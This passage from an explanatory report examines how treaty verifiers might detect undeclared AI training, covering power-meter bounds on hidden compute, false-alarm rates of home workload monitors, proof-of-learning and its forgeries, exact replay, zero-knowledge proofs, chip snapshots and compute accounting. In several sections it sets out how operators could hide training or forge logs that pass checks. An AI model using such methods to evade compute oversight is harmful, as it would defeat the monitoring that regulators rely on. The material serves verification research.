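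energy limit = *sh* + *b*, where *s* = (*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ) ÷ *r*꜀ and *b* = Δ*E* ÷ (*r*꜀*C*)

The hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the period, which leaves at most 1 − *h*. Hidden operations can run γ times as fast as declared ones, so the free time has room for (1 − *h*)γ. The operator has to stay within both limits, so the smaller one applies:

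β(*h*) = min[*sh* + *b*, (1 − *h*)γ]

For the A100, the declared work uses 16-bit numbers. The hidden work that takes the least energy per operation uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast, so γ = 2. Each of these hidden operations takes 0.51 picojoules, so *s* = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14. The overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts, and the chip's top speed is 312 trillion operations a second, which gives *b* = 0.26.

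When the declared work uses 10 per cent of the chip, the energy limit applies and β is 0.47. When it uses 80 per cent, there is spare energy but little free time, and β is 0.40. The maximum comes where the two limits are equal:

2.14*h* + 0.26 = 2(1 − *h*), so *h* = 0.42 and β = 1.16

In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden operations run faster than the declared ones.

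### Between 0.41 and 0.059

The 1.16 is an upper limit, and real hardware may be unable to reach it. It assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all take their lowest possible energy in the same period. To find out how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson, Baker and Graham built pairs of runs on an A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work, and one also did hidden work while using about the same total energy. The most they could hide was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, while the formula allows 0.72 at the same level of declared work.

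An operator couldn't necessarily hide useful training equal to the full 0.41, because the hidden operations used only 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy used to multiply zeros. Operations in part of a real language model, running on real text, used at least 2.53 picojoules each. The same energy would have been enough for useful work equal to only about 9 per cent of the chip's capacity.

The upper limit falls if the verifier knows or can assume more about the hidden work. In the table, each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

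| What the verifier knows or assumes | Highest β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| Its energy cost, from re-running it on the verifier's own hardware at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in the tested language model | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead was that of a card in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work helps because the verifier no longer has to allow for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. But the operator's chip may have run at a different clock speed, which changes the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. Verifiers can't yet reliably check the clock speed, so the limit stays at about 1. The 0.34 also holds only if the verifier's hardware matches the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. Cards of the same model agreed that closely, but nobody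 has tested different models.

The last two rows depend on assumptions about the operator's behaviour, so the 0.059 is a best case for one kind of chip. Several of the paper's simplifications favour the verifier. The researchers used the chip's own energy counter, while a building meter would also include cooling and power-supply losses. They couldn't vary the clock speed, as an operator could. They studied single chips and had no formula for a building, where the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips.

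Even a share of 0.059 would allow a lot of hidden computation in a large data centre. If the same share applied to each of 1,000 A100s, they could do 1.8 × 10¹⁶ hidden operations a second and would reach 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty's reporting threshold, in just over six days.

### Why the pattern is easier to check than the amount

The two studies are compatible because they use different information from the same meter. The tracker needs only the timing of the rises and falls in power. If thousands of chips pause together once a second, the pulse appears even if the operator doubles the energy per operation from one picojoule to two. The calculation of hidden work uses only the total energy, which stays the same if the operator disrupts this rhythm by reordering the work.

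The size of the pulse doesn't show the amount of training either, since it also depends on the energy per operation. A building meter is therefore most useful where the operator has declared that no training will take place, because any unexplained pulse is then a reason to inspect. It is much less useful where the operator may train up to a limit. The tracker would detect the permitted run, but neither the pulse nor the energy total would show whether it stopped at 9 × 10²¹ FLOP or continued to 2 × 10²².

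In a home, total electricity use is more informative than its pattern over time, but only in extreme cases. A graphics card drawing 350 watts around the clock would take one to three years to reach 10²² FLOP and would use about 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That is more than a typical British household uses for everything else. The electricity company could see the increase on an ordinary bill, but an electric car or a heat pump can add about as much.

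## From error rates to false alarms

Far more households own an electric car or a heat pump than train a neural network around the clock, so an unusually high electricity bill is almost never a sign of training. A better sensor reduces false flags but doesn't eliminate them. When training is rare, even a low error rate among everyone else can produce more false flags than there are people training.

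### How many flags are right

The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate *p*, the detection rate *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* devices, *pN* are training, and the monitor flags *prN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are not training, and the monitor wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*fN* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels *N*:

share of flags that are right = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

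Suppose a government checked 100 million home computers once, when 1 in 10,000 was training. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured (*r* = 98.9 per cent and *f* = 3.06 per cent), the monitor would flag 9,890 of the 10,000 computers that were training and about 3.06 million of the 99.99 million that weren't. About 1 flag in 310 would be correct.

A better detection rate would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 10,000, only 1 flag in 307 would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more. For half the flags to be correct, false flags must equal correct ones, so *f* = *pr* ÷ (1 − *p*), or about 1 in 10,000. That is roughly 1/300 of the measured rate. For nine flags in ten to be correct, *f* would have to be about 1 in 91,000.

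The table keeps the measured error rates and changes only the base rate.

| Share of devices training | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 310 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 31,000 |

In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, 97.4 per cent of flags were right, because most of the windows came from training.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. There appears to be no published count of how many people train neural networks at home, and any count would depend on what qualifies as training. If every game with a lighting network counted as training, the base rate could be much higher, and more flags would be correct, but the additional correct flags would not lead to anyone a regulator cares about. If only runs above 10²² FLOP counted, the base rate would be close to zero.

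The figure of 100 million is a round number of about the right size. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* reports that 12.5 million graphics cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026 and forecasts 193 million in use by 2030. Peddie's *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter* also counts the weaker graphics processors built into ordinary chips, and forecasts almost 3 billion by 2029. A larger total means more false flags, but the share of flags that are correct stays the same.

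### Alarms that people stop answering

Computer security researchers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small office network that writes a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about 10 records, would affect 2 records in 100,000. If a detector caught all of these records but also flagged 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it caught only 70 per cent of them, 42 per cent of its alarms would be false.

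Axelsson then grouped the records into 100,000 events a day. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the network's one security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed intrusions do, and that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect, not with the number of harmless events.

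False alarms can also make security officers stop trusting a monitor. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have lost all trust in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Half the warnings from a home monitor with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would be false. Frequent false alarms also help intruders. Axelsson cites old security lore that a burglar should try an alarmed building during working hours, because the guards are used to false alarms then and may ignore a real one.

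*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

### A whole evening of windows

In the example so far, the monitor checks each computer once. If it instead classified each computer every 30 seconds for four hours every evening, it would make 480 classifications per computer. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, it would wrongly flag each innocent computer about 15 times an evening. If the errors were scattered at random, only about 33 of the 99.99 million innocent computers would go the whole evening without a flag.

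Even the stricter rate of 1 in 10,000 is too high when the monitor runs all evening. Over 480 windows, it would flag 4.7 per cent of innocent computers, or 4.7 million a day. To flag only 1 innocent computer in 10,000 each day, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 1 window in 4.8 million.

The usual remedy is to require several flags in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that three given consecutive windows are all misclassified is 0.0306³, or about 1 in 35,000. Each additional flag required makes a false alarm about 33 times less likely.

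The monitor's errors on real computers are unlikely to be independent, because people run the same program for hours. Suppose that 3.06 per cent of innocent computers run a game that looks like training in every window, and that the monitor never flags the others. The average false-positive rate is the same as before, but the alarm rule no longer affects how many innocent computers set off an alarm.

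| Flags in a row needed | Innocent computers in alarm each day, errors scattered at random | Innocent computers in alarm each day, all errors from one game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost all 99.99 million | 3.06 million |
| 3 | 1.3 million | 3.06 million |
| 4 | 41,000 | 3.06 million |
| 5 | 1,200 | 3.06 million |

Real errors probably fall between the two columns. A published average can't show where, so researchers would also need to report how often the monitor flags each program.

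Overlapping windows also weaken the rule. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, five consecutive windows together covered only nine seconds, so one odd moment could affect them all.

The betting method that Kimpson, Baker and Graham used on building meters limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 1,000. Even so, it could produce 100,000 false alarms on 100 million home computers.

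Requiring five flags in a row does little to weaken detection of undisguised training. It delays the alarm by two and a half minutes and misses runs shorter than that. The effect on detecting disguised training is harder to estimate. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged only 43 per cent of windows under one disguise. At that rate, about 98 per cent of four-hour sessions would still contain five flags in a row, but only if the misses were random.

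### How much testing a low rate needs

A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, known as the 95 per cent upper limit. For more than about 30 trials, it is close to a simple fraction:

upper limit = 3 ÷ *n*

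Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting new operations with no deaths. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above 3 per cent, but not one of 2 per cent.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 537 runs that involved no training, and they report perfect accuracy on new runs when nobody had disguised the training. If the classifier flagged none of the 537, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 3 ÷ 537, or 0.56 per cent. At that rate, a monitor on 100 million home computers would raise about 560,000 false flags, and only about 1 flag in 57 would be right. So even a perfect score in this test wouldn't show that the monitor was good enough for homes.

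The real limit is weaker because the runs weren't independent. They came from only about 56 different workloads, each repeated on different chips or with different settings. The limit on the share of workloads that always look like training depends on the number of workloads tested, so it is 3 ÷ 56, or 5.4 per cent. The rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the monitor will encounter. For example, a test without games sets no limit on false alarms from games, however many runs it includes.

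The same reasoning works for time. If false alarms arrive independently at a steady rate, a monitor that raises none in *T* hours has an upper limit of 3 ÷ *T* false alarms an hour. The current-based monitor raised no alarms in 0.475 hours of declared decode, so its limit is 3 ÷ 0.475, or about 6.3 an hour. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 chips would get 6,300 false alarms an hour. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it was below one a day per chip would take three days of decode without an alarm. Showing that it was below one a year would take three years on one chip or about 26 hours on 1,000 chips, provided the chips ran a realistic mixture of work.

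For home computers, ruling out a daily false-alarm rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 computers, each monitored for one evening, with no false alarms. This is feasible with volunteers, but they would have to come from 30,000 different households. If 300 households were monitored for 100 evenings instead, each household would mostly play the same few games.

### When a tax authority acted on its flags

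A British benefit check shows what can happen when officials act on such flags. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC, the tax authority, looked for people who had moved abroad but were still receiving Child Benefit, a payment for families living in the UK.

In a 2024 pilot, the government compared the records of 200,000 claimants with airline data to find people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC investigated 4,183 of the matches. It found that 54 per cent were ineligible and 46 per cent, or 1,938 people, were eligible or had payroll records that cleared them. If nearly all the unflagged claimants were eligible too, the false-positive rate was about 1 per cent. Almost half the flags were still wrong because only about 1 per cent of claimants turned out to be ineligible.

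During the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs of a British job before contacting anyone. HMRC dropped this check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025, because its temporary staff lacked the experience to do it. It suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and then asked them to prove where they lived. Some received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 38 per cent as ineligible and cleared 59 per cent, or 14,156 people. The pilot and the expansion aren't strictly comparable. The travel data now covered five years instead of one, and HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by phone, which may have cleared some ineligible people. But HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply, so the 38 per cent may include some eligible people.

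Some of the errors were systematic, like those from a game that always looks like training. Flight records made it seem that people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home by land through Ireland had never returned, and checking those records again would have given the same wrong answer. Payroll records were a different kind of evidence. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the payroll check, it cleared 5,327 people.

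HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. Eligible families still had their payments suspended, because staff acted before they had the evidence that would have cleared those families.

HMRC estimates that the 23,794 cases still saved £60 million, so a check with many false flags can be worth its cost to a government. A monitor for home training would produce a much larger share of false flags. At the assumed base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 99 in 100 flags would be wrong even with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

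Published error figures can also mislead people who compare them with *f*. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers companies that scan private messages for child sexual abuse. For 2024, Google reported 0.54 per cent and the social network Yubo reported 13 per cent. Both figures are the share of all flags that human reviewers didn't uphold. Meta's 0.12 per cent counts only decisions that it reversed after users appealed, which leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged.

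Google's figure is for finding copies of known illegal files, while Yubo's is for detecting new material and attempts to groom children. Exact matching can work even when the base rate is tiny. Microsoft found about 26,000 illegal items among 9.6 billion in 2024, or roughly 1 in 370,000. A workload monitor has no list of known training runs to match against, so its task is closer to Yubo's.

### Reducing false alarms and what it costs

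**A higher threshold.** The verifier can require stronger evidence before raising a flag. Rahman and Tajdari report their classifier's error rates at only one threshold, so nobody knows how much training it would miss at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. If the detection rate fell to 50 per cent, the monitor would flag 5,000 of the 10,000 computers that were training and about 10,000 that weren't. Disguised training would probably make up much of the 5,000 it missed, because it looks most like harmless work.

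The verifier can run a second test on only the flagged computers. If this test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would cut false flags from 3.06 million to about 94,000 and correct flags only from 9,890 to 9,781. About 1 flag in 11 would be right. With a third such test, 77 per cent of flags would be right, and the monitor would have missed only 326 of the 10,000.

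A second check will make independent mistakes only if it uses different evidence from the first, as the payroll check did. A second classifier that used the same power readings would probably be wrong about the same games. Measuring activity in the graphics units would help more. But any test for training will still flag a game that trains a lighting network, because the game really is training.

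Requiring every test to agree also helps people who disguise their training, since they only have to fool one of the tests. If each test caught a disguise 43 per cent of the time, two independent tests would both catch it only 18 per cent of the time.

With a **size limit**, the monitor can add up flagged hours and raise an alarm only when the total is large. A limit of 500 flagged hours a month would exclude everyone who plays for four hours a day, even if their game looked like training in every window. Of these measures, only this one handles a game that is always flagged. It would still catch some innocent people, such as those who render films or donate computing time to science around the clock.

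The drawback is that the monitor ignores all small training runs. That is acceptable under a limit of 10²² FLOP, which a home computer running four hours a day would take 6 to 18 years to reach, but not to a regulator worried about small harmful models, such as the one in Shavit's drone example. An owner could also stay below the limit by using several computers.

**Human review.** Officials can look into each flag before anyone acts on it. At 15 minutes per flag, reviewing the 3.06 million flags from a single check of each computer would occupy nearly 500 people for a year. HMRC handled almost one phone call for every suspended claimant, and the same rate here would mean nearly 3 million calls.

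Reviewers would also miss some training. A reviewer who handled 30 flags a day would see a correct one about once every ten working days, and could be right 99.7 per cent of the time by dismissing every flag unread. To do better, the reviewer would need evidence from inside a private computer.

Review is more practical in a data centre, even though the monitor runs all day. With 30-second windows and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, each chip would produce about 88 false flags a day. But one job often occupies hundreds of chips for days, so a single explanation from the operator's staff can resolve thousands of flags.

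## Asking for proof of what was trained

An operator's explanation of an alarm is only useful if the verifier can check it. Suppose a company says it used its chips last week to fine-tune a small medical model, which its permit allows. The verifier could ask for the training records and repeat part of the training to see whether it gives the same result.

### Re-running part of a training run

Researchers first developed this idea to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief may have a model's finished parameters, but only the real owner has the history of how they came about. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned that history into evidence:

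1. During training, the operator saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. The operator also records the settings, which examples went into each step, and a hash of those examples, so that nobody can substitute others later.
2. The verifier checks that the first checkpoint looks like fresh random numbers. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
3. The verifier chooses some segments of the log, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the *k* steps with the recorded examples.
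4. The verifier accepts a segment if the distance between the recomputed parameters and the recorded ones is at most δ, a tolerance set in advance.

The check in step 2 prevents a thief from training a stolen model for a few more steps and passing it off as new, because parameters quickly stop looking random once training starts. In the tests, one small image network failed the check after an average of seven training steps, and another after one.

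A network with a single parameter, *w*, is enough to show the re-running. It predicts *y* as *w* × *x*, and its error on an example is (*wx* − *y*)². Each training step follows this rule:

new *w* = *w* − 0.05 × 2*x*(*wx* − *y*)

The operator's log contains a checkpoint of 1.00, then the examples (*x* = 2, *y* = 6) and (*x* = 1, *y* = 3), then a checkpoint of 1.92. The verifier starts from 1.00. The first example raises *w* by 0.05 × 16, to 1.80, and the second raises it by 0.05 × 2.4, to 1.92, which matches the log. If the verifier's chip rounded differently and gave 1.9203, the segment would still pass with a δ of 0.001. But if the operator had secretly trained on a third example, (*x* = 1, *y* = 5), the second checkpoint would be 2.228, the verifier's result would differ from it by 0.308, and the segment would fail.

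### Why the tolerance can't be zero

Chips keep a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a chip keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when it adds from left to right, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. It comes to 1,010 when the chip adds the two fours first. GPUs split long sums among thousands of arithmetic units, and different GPU models combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a calculation that comes to 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

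These differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues measured them on a small image network, as a share of the distance between two independently trained networks. After one repeated step, the difference was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting point and the same examples in the same order, it was 0.96, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained network. Software settings meant to remove randomness reduced the difference only to 0.57.

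The verifier therefore has to check short segments and set δ above the error of an honest segment and far below the distance between unrelated networks. Short segments require many checkpoints. Each checkpoint of a billion-parameter model trained with Adam takes about 12 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints fill 12 terabytes.

Re-running every segment would also take the verifier as much computation as the original training. Jia and colleagues suggested checking only the largest changes to the model's weights in each pass through the data. They expected a forger's shortcuts to produce unusually large changes, because honest training steps tend to be small.

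### Forged records that passed

Zhang and colleagues soon reported that they could forge logs that passed this check, using less computation than honest training. A forger can hide false entries within the tolerance, because the verifier has to accept any discrepancy smaller than δ as rounding, or in the segments that spot checks miss, because the verifier leaves most of the log unchecked. If 1 per cent of segments are false and the verifier checks 100 at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A predictable rule for choosing segments can be worse than random selection, since a forger can plan around it.

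Fang, Jia and other members of the original group replied in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, which accepted that the method had weaknesses but disputed how serious they were. The forged logs had 100 steps between checkpoints, and the reply argued that the verifier should choose this number. With 10 steps, the forgery failed on one of the image collections. The reported rounding errors were about a tenth of what the group had found between different machines, which suggested that Zhang and colleagues had made and checked their logs on the same machine. The reply proposed keeping the training data from forgers and publishing only its hash.

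The group's later work was much less reassuring. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) produced forgeries that worked under different verifier settings and took a fraction of the computation earlier ones had needed. They concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better theory of how training behaves. For example, nobody knows whether having the finished model always reduces the computation needed to invent a plausible training history for it.

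A treaty verifier would face a stronger forger than a court deciding who owns a model. In an ownership dispute, the forger is a thief who has only the finished parameters and wants to save computation. An operator hiding a banned run has the real training history to work from, and Shavit notes that such an operator might put more resources into the forgery than into the training itself. The verifier's one advantage is that the operator must commit to a record before learning how it will be tested. The verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

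### Tying the record to its data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a stricter version called proof-of-training-data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The operator has to show both that someone did the work and which data produced the model.

The scheme calculates the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in any example completely changes both, so a forger can't choose starting parameters or an order that would steer training towards a particular result.

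The second part of the scheme uses a kind of short-term memory. Just after a model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect then fades. The verifier can measure this for each checkpoint:

memorisation = average error on text kept out of training − error on the text in question

If the log is accurate, memorisation should be highest for the text listed just before the checkpoint. Measuring memorisation requires only forward passes on about 1 per cent of the examples, so the verifier can test every segment and re-run only the suspicious ones. Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests use 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

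The researchers tested the scheme on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and found the same memory effect in published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. The tests exposed invented checkpoints and a log stitched together from two runs, and could also detect when the operator had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the declared text.

Undeclared additions to the training data are harder to catch, because the verifier can't measure memorisation of text it has never seen. Adding 50 per cent more text of the same kind, or 5 per cent from a different source, moved the parameters noticeably further than expected, and re-running the segment confirmed it. A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. Baker and colleagues note that the attacks studied so far involve false data, starting points and checkpoints, but not deceptive training code.

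Reinforcement learning is a larger gap because the model generates its own training data during training, so there is no complete dataset to hash at the start.

The tests also rely on observed patterns, so someone may find a way around them. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (USENIX Security 2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues argue that earlier schemes were quickly defeated because they relied on intuition in this way. They modelled a wide range of forgeries mathematically and worked out what distinguishes them from honest records. A scheme built on that analysis resisted the attacks that had broken its predecessors. The analysis covers only forgeries that fit the model, and it is still meant to settle who owns a network.

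### Removing the tolerance

If every chip gave exactly the same answer, δ could be zero. *Verde* (2025) describes software that makes different chips add numbers in the same order. The software increased the time taken to train a billion-parameter language model on an A100 by about 60 per cent.

The company Gensyn has since trained a complete model this way. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.61-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about four weeks. By the usual rule, that is roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little under half the draft treaty's reporting threshold. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can re-run a step on a gaming card or an Apple computer and should get the same result to the last bit.

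Exact replay exposes even small false changes in the steps a verifier re-runs, but spot checks can miss false steps elsewhere. The run had about 85,000 steps. If a verifier re-ran 300 random steps and found no mismatch, then by the rule of three they could be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of all steps, or about 850, were false. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check different steps until they have covered the whole run.

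Training was about five times slower than with well-optimised ordinary software. Gensyn accepted the slowdown to make a point about openness. A company racing its competitors would fight any rule that imposed such a slowdown.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) offers a compromise with much less overhead. Its software takes a compact fingerprint of the parameters at every update and re-runs a few randomly chosen updates during training. On a 2-billion-parameter model, it added at most 19 per cent to the training time and 11 per cent to memory use. The practical version depends on a disguised program on the operator's machine, which signs the record and which the operator supposedly can't imitate or alter. That may be good enough for researchers who want others to believe their results, but a government with full control of the machine and a skilled security agency might be able to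 defeat it.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

Re-running a segment exposes the operator's data and parameters to whoever does it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a mathematical certificate that someone did a calculation correctly, and the verifier can check it without learning the private inputs. An operator could in principle prove every training step this way.

The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the certificate. According to figures collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system called Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image network with 10 million parameters, although checking the proof takes only 0.13 seconds. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Progress has been fast, and Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes less than a second per step for a network of about that size.

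Proving only the training of a small add-on makes it feasible to use larger models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens, and a final certificate of about 4 megabytes that a laptop can check in a fifth of a second. A hobbyist's fine-tuning run might be provable at that speed, but Gensyn's 400 billion tokens would take about a century.

Liang and colleagues reach 13 billion parameters by proving a model's performance instead of its training. The operator first publishes a code that fixes the model's parameters. The verifier then chooses some text, and the operator proves how well the model predicts it. By adding up separately measured parts of the calculation, they estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable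 AI* (2026) classifies such proofs separately from proofs of every training update.

Such a proof could help with the improvement test by letting a verifier compare a declared model before and after a workload without seeing the model's parameters. But the proof doesn't show where the model came from, and the operator might have copied it.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What the verifier can establish |
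|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training computation, plus any re-runs | The run used roughly the declared data |
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion | Training about 5 times slower | Each re-run step is exactly as declared |
| Fingerprints and random replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more training time | Few updates are false, if the signing program is secure |
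| Zero-knowledge proof of each step (Kaizen) | 10 million | 882 seconds per step | Every proved step is as declared |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the result (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 131 seconds per test | How well the model predicts the chosen text |

### Snapshots the owner has to explain

In all of these methods, the operator decides which run to present. Shavit proposed in 2023 that the chips collect some of the evidence themselves. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy the part of the model in the chip's memory, and store a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could put harmless parameters in memory just before each copy.

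Inspectors would later pick chips at random and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce a record of the training that led to the hashed parameters. The two sides would check the record together on an isolated group of computers that both trust, so the data would never leave it. An owner without a valid record would fail the inspection.

Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s, and 314 of them spend a year on a run that has already passed the legal limit. A randomly chosen chip has a 0.314 per cent chance of being one of the 314. Chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance that a chip has taken at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − *e*⁻³, or 95 per cent. Each inspection therefore has a 0.298 per cent chance of finding the run. If inspectors check 771 chips over the year, the chance that they all miss it is:

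(1 − 0.00298)⁷⁷¹ ≈ 0.10

Inspecting fewer than 1 chip in 100 gives a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. Using fewer chips for longer barely improves the owner's chance of avoiding detection. Shavit estimated that covering 10 million chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 230 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Those 314 chips do about 10²⁵ FLOP in the year. Lower limits need many more inspections. By the same formula, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 7,600 inspections a year for this owner, and a limit of 10²² FLOP would take about 760,000, which is more than seven inspections per chip.

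The scheme also depends on two things that Shavit could not supply. The first is a way for inspectors to reject forged training records, and the fixes so far do not provide one. The second is a way for the chip's software to detect when to take a snapshot. AI chips also run climate models, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell that work from training. Until someone found one, owners would have to exempt some of their chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. The newer workload classifiers might help inspectors find exempt chips that appear to be training.

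### Proving that nothing else ran

Proof-of-learning can show that a company did a particular training run, but enforcing a ban requires evidence that it didn't do any banned ones. Suppose a company with 1,000 H100s hands over a flawless record of a permitted run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. At half their top speed, the chips would have finished it in under three hours. They could have spent the other 717 hours of the month training a banned model, and the record of the permitted run would be the same. A company that broke the ban wouldn't volunteer a record of the banned run.

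One way to get that evidence is to account for everything the chips did. Scher and Thiergart describe this as "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of all its workloads, the verifier checks it, and the operator then has to show that too little capacity is left over for a violation:

unexplained computation = chips × time × top speed − verified computation

In a 30-day month, 1,000 H100s can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The operator has to account for 61 per cent of that capacity to rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP during the month, and 99.6 per cent to rule out one of 10²² FLOP. Gaps also add up from month to month, so an operator who always left 1 per cent unexplained could reach 10²² FLOP in 12 days and 10²⁴ in a little over three years.

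Accounting for chip use can rule out undeclared training only if the verifier knows about every chip and can check every kind of work on it, including inference, simulations and idle time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside each chip that would issue a receipt for every workload and confirm when the chip was idle. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

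Inference is becoming easier to check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can exactly reproduce the output of Nvidia chips without slowing them down. The software must avoid one class of operations, and the operator must record details such as the chip model, the parameters and how the work was divided. The verifier could then check a chatbot by re-running a small random sample of its answers.

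Genuine answers don't prove that the chip was fully occupied. If the verifier counts operations, a server generating text for one user leaves almost all of its capacity unexplained, because its arithmetic units are mostly idle. If the verifier counts hours instead, the server appears fully used, but training could be running alongside the chatbot. So the verifier also needs a way to rule out hidden work on a busy chip.

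*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that power meters can't yet set a tight enough limit on covert compute. A current probe like Kimpson's may be more useful. A verifier could use re-runs to confirm the declared work and the probe to look for anything added to it.

Full accounting is still a plan, and it assumes that the data centre's operator has agreed to it. Even with that agreement, re-running work requires shared computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" because both sides have to trust those computers with secrets.

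### A home computer has nothing to show

Someone who spent the evening playing games has no dataset, checkpoints or finished model to present. To re-run the games, a verifier would need every key press and its exact timing, and the original images needed to check the result would have been discarded. If a game trained a lighting network, a snapshot might contain its parameters, but the owner would have no record to explain them. An owner who had trained a banned model and deleted the files would also have nothing to present.

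A hobbyist who did train something is in a better position. If a monitor flagged the computer, the hobbyist could hand over a log showing that the run was small. The log wouldn't rule out a second run, though. To rule one out, the hobbyist would have to account for every hour the computer was on, which would mean recording practically everything the household did with it.

A home computer would need at least a year to perform 10²² FLOP, so if that is the limit, nobody needs to ask its owner for proof of what was trained over any shorter period. Even if the owner explained none of the computer's use, it could not have exceeded the limit. This no longer holds if the limit falls far enough, or if many computers train the same model together.

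## Training split across devices and sessions

A hundred home computers training one model together could perform 10²² FLOP in about 4 to 11 days, ignoring coordination overhead, with each doing a hundredth of the work. To enforce a limit on the total computation used to train a model, a verifier has to recognise that each computer is training and that all of them are training the same model.

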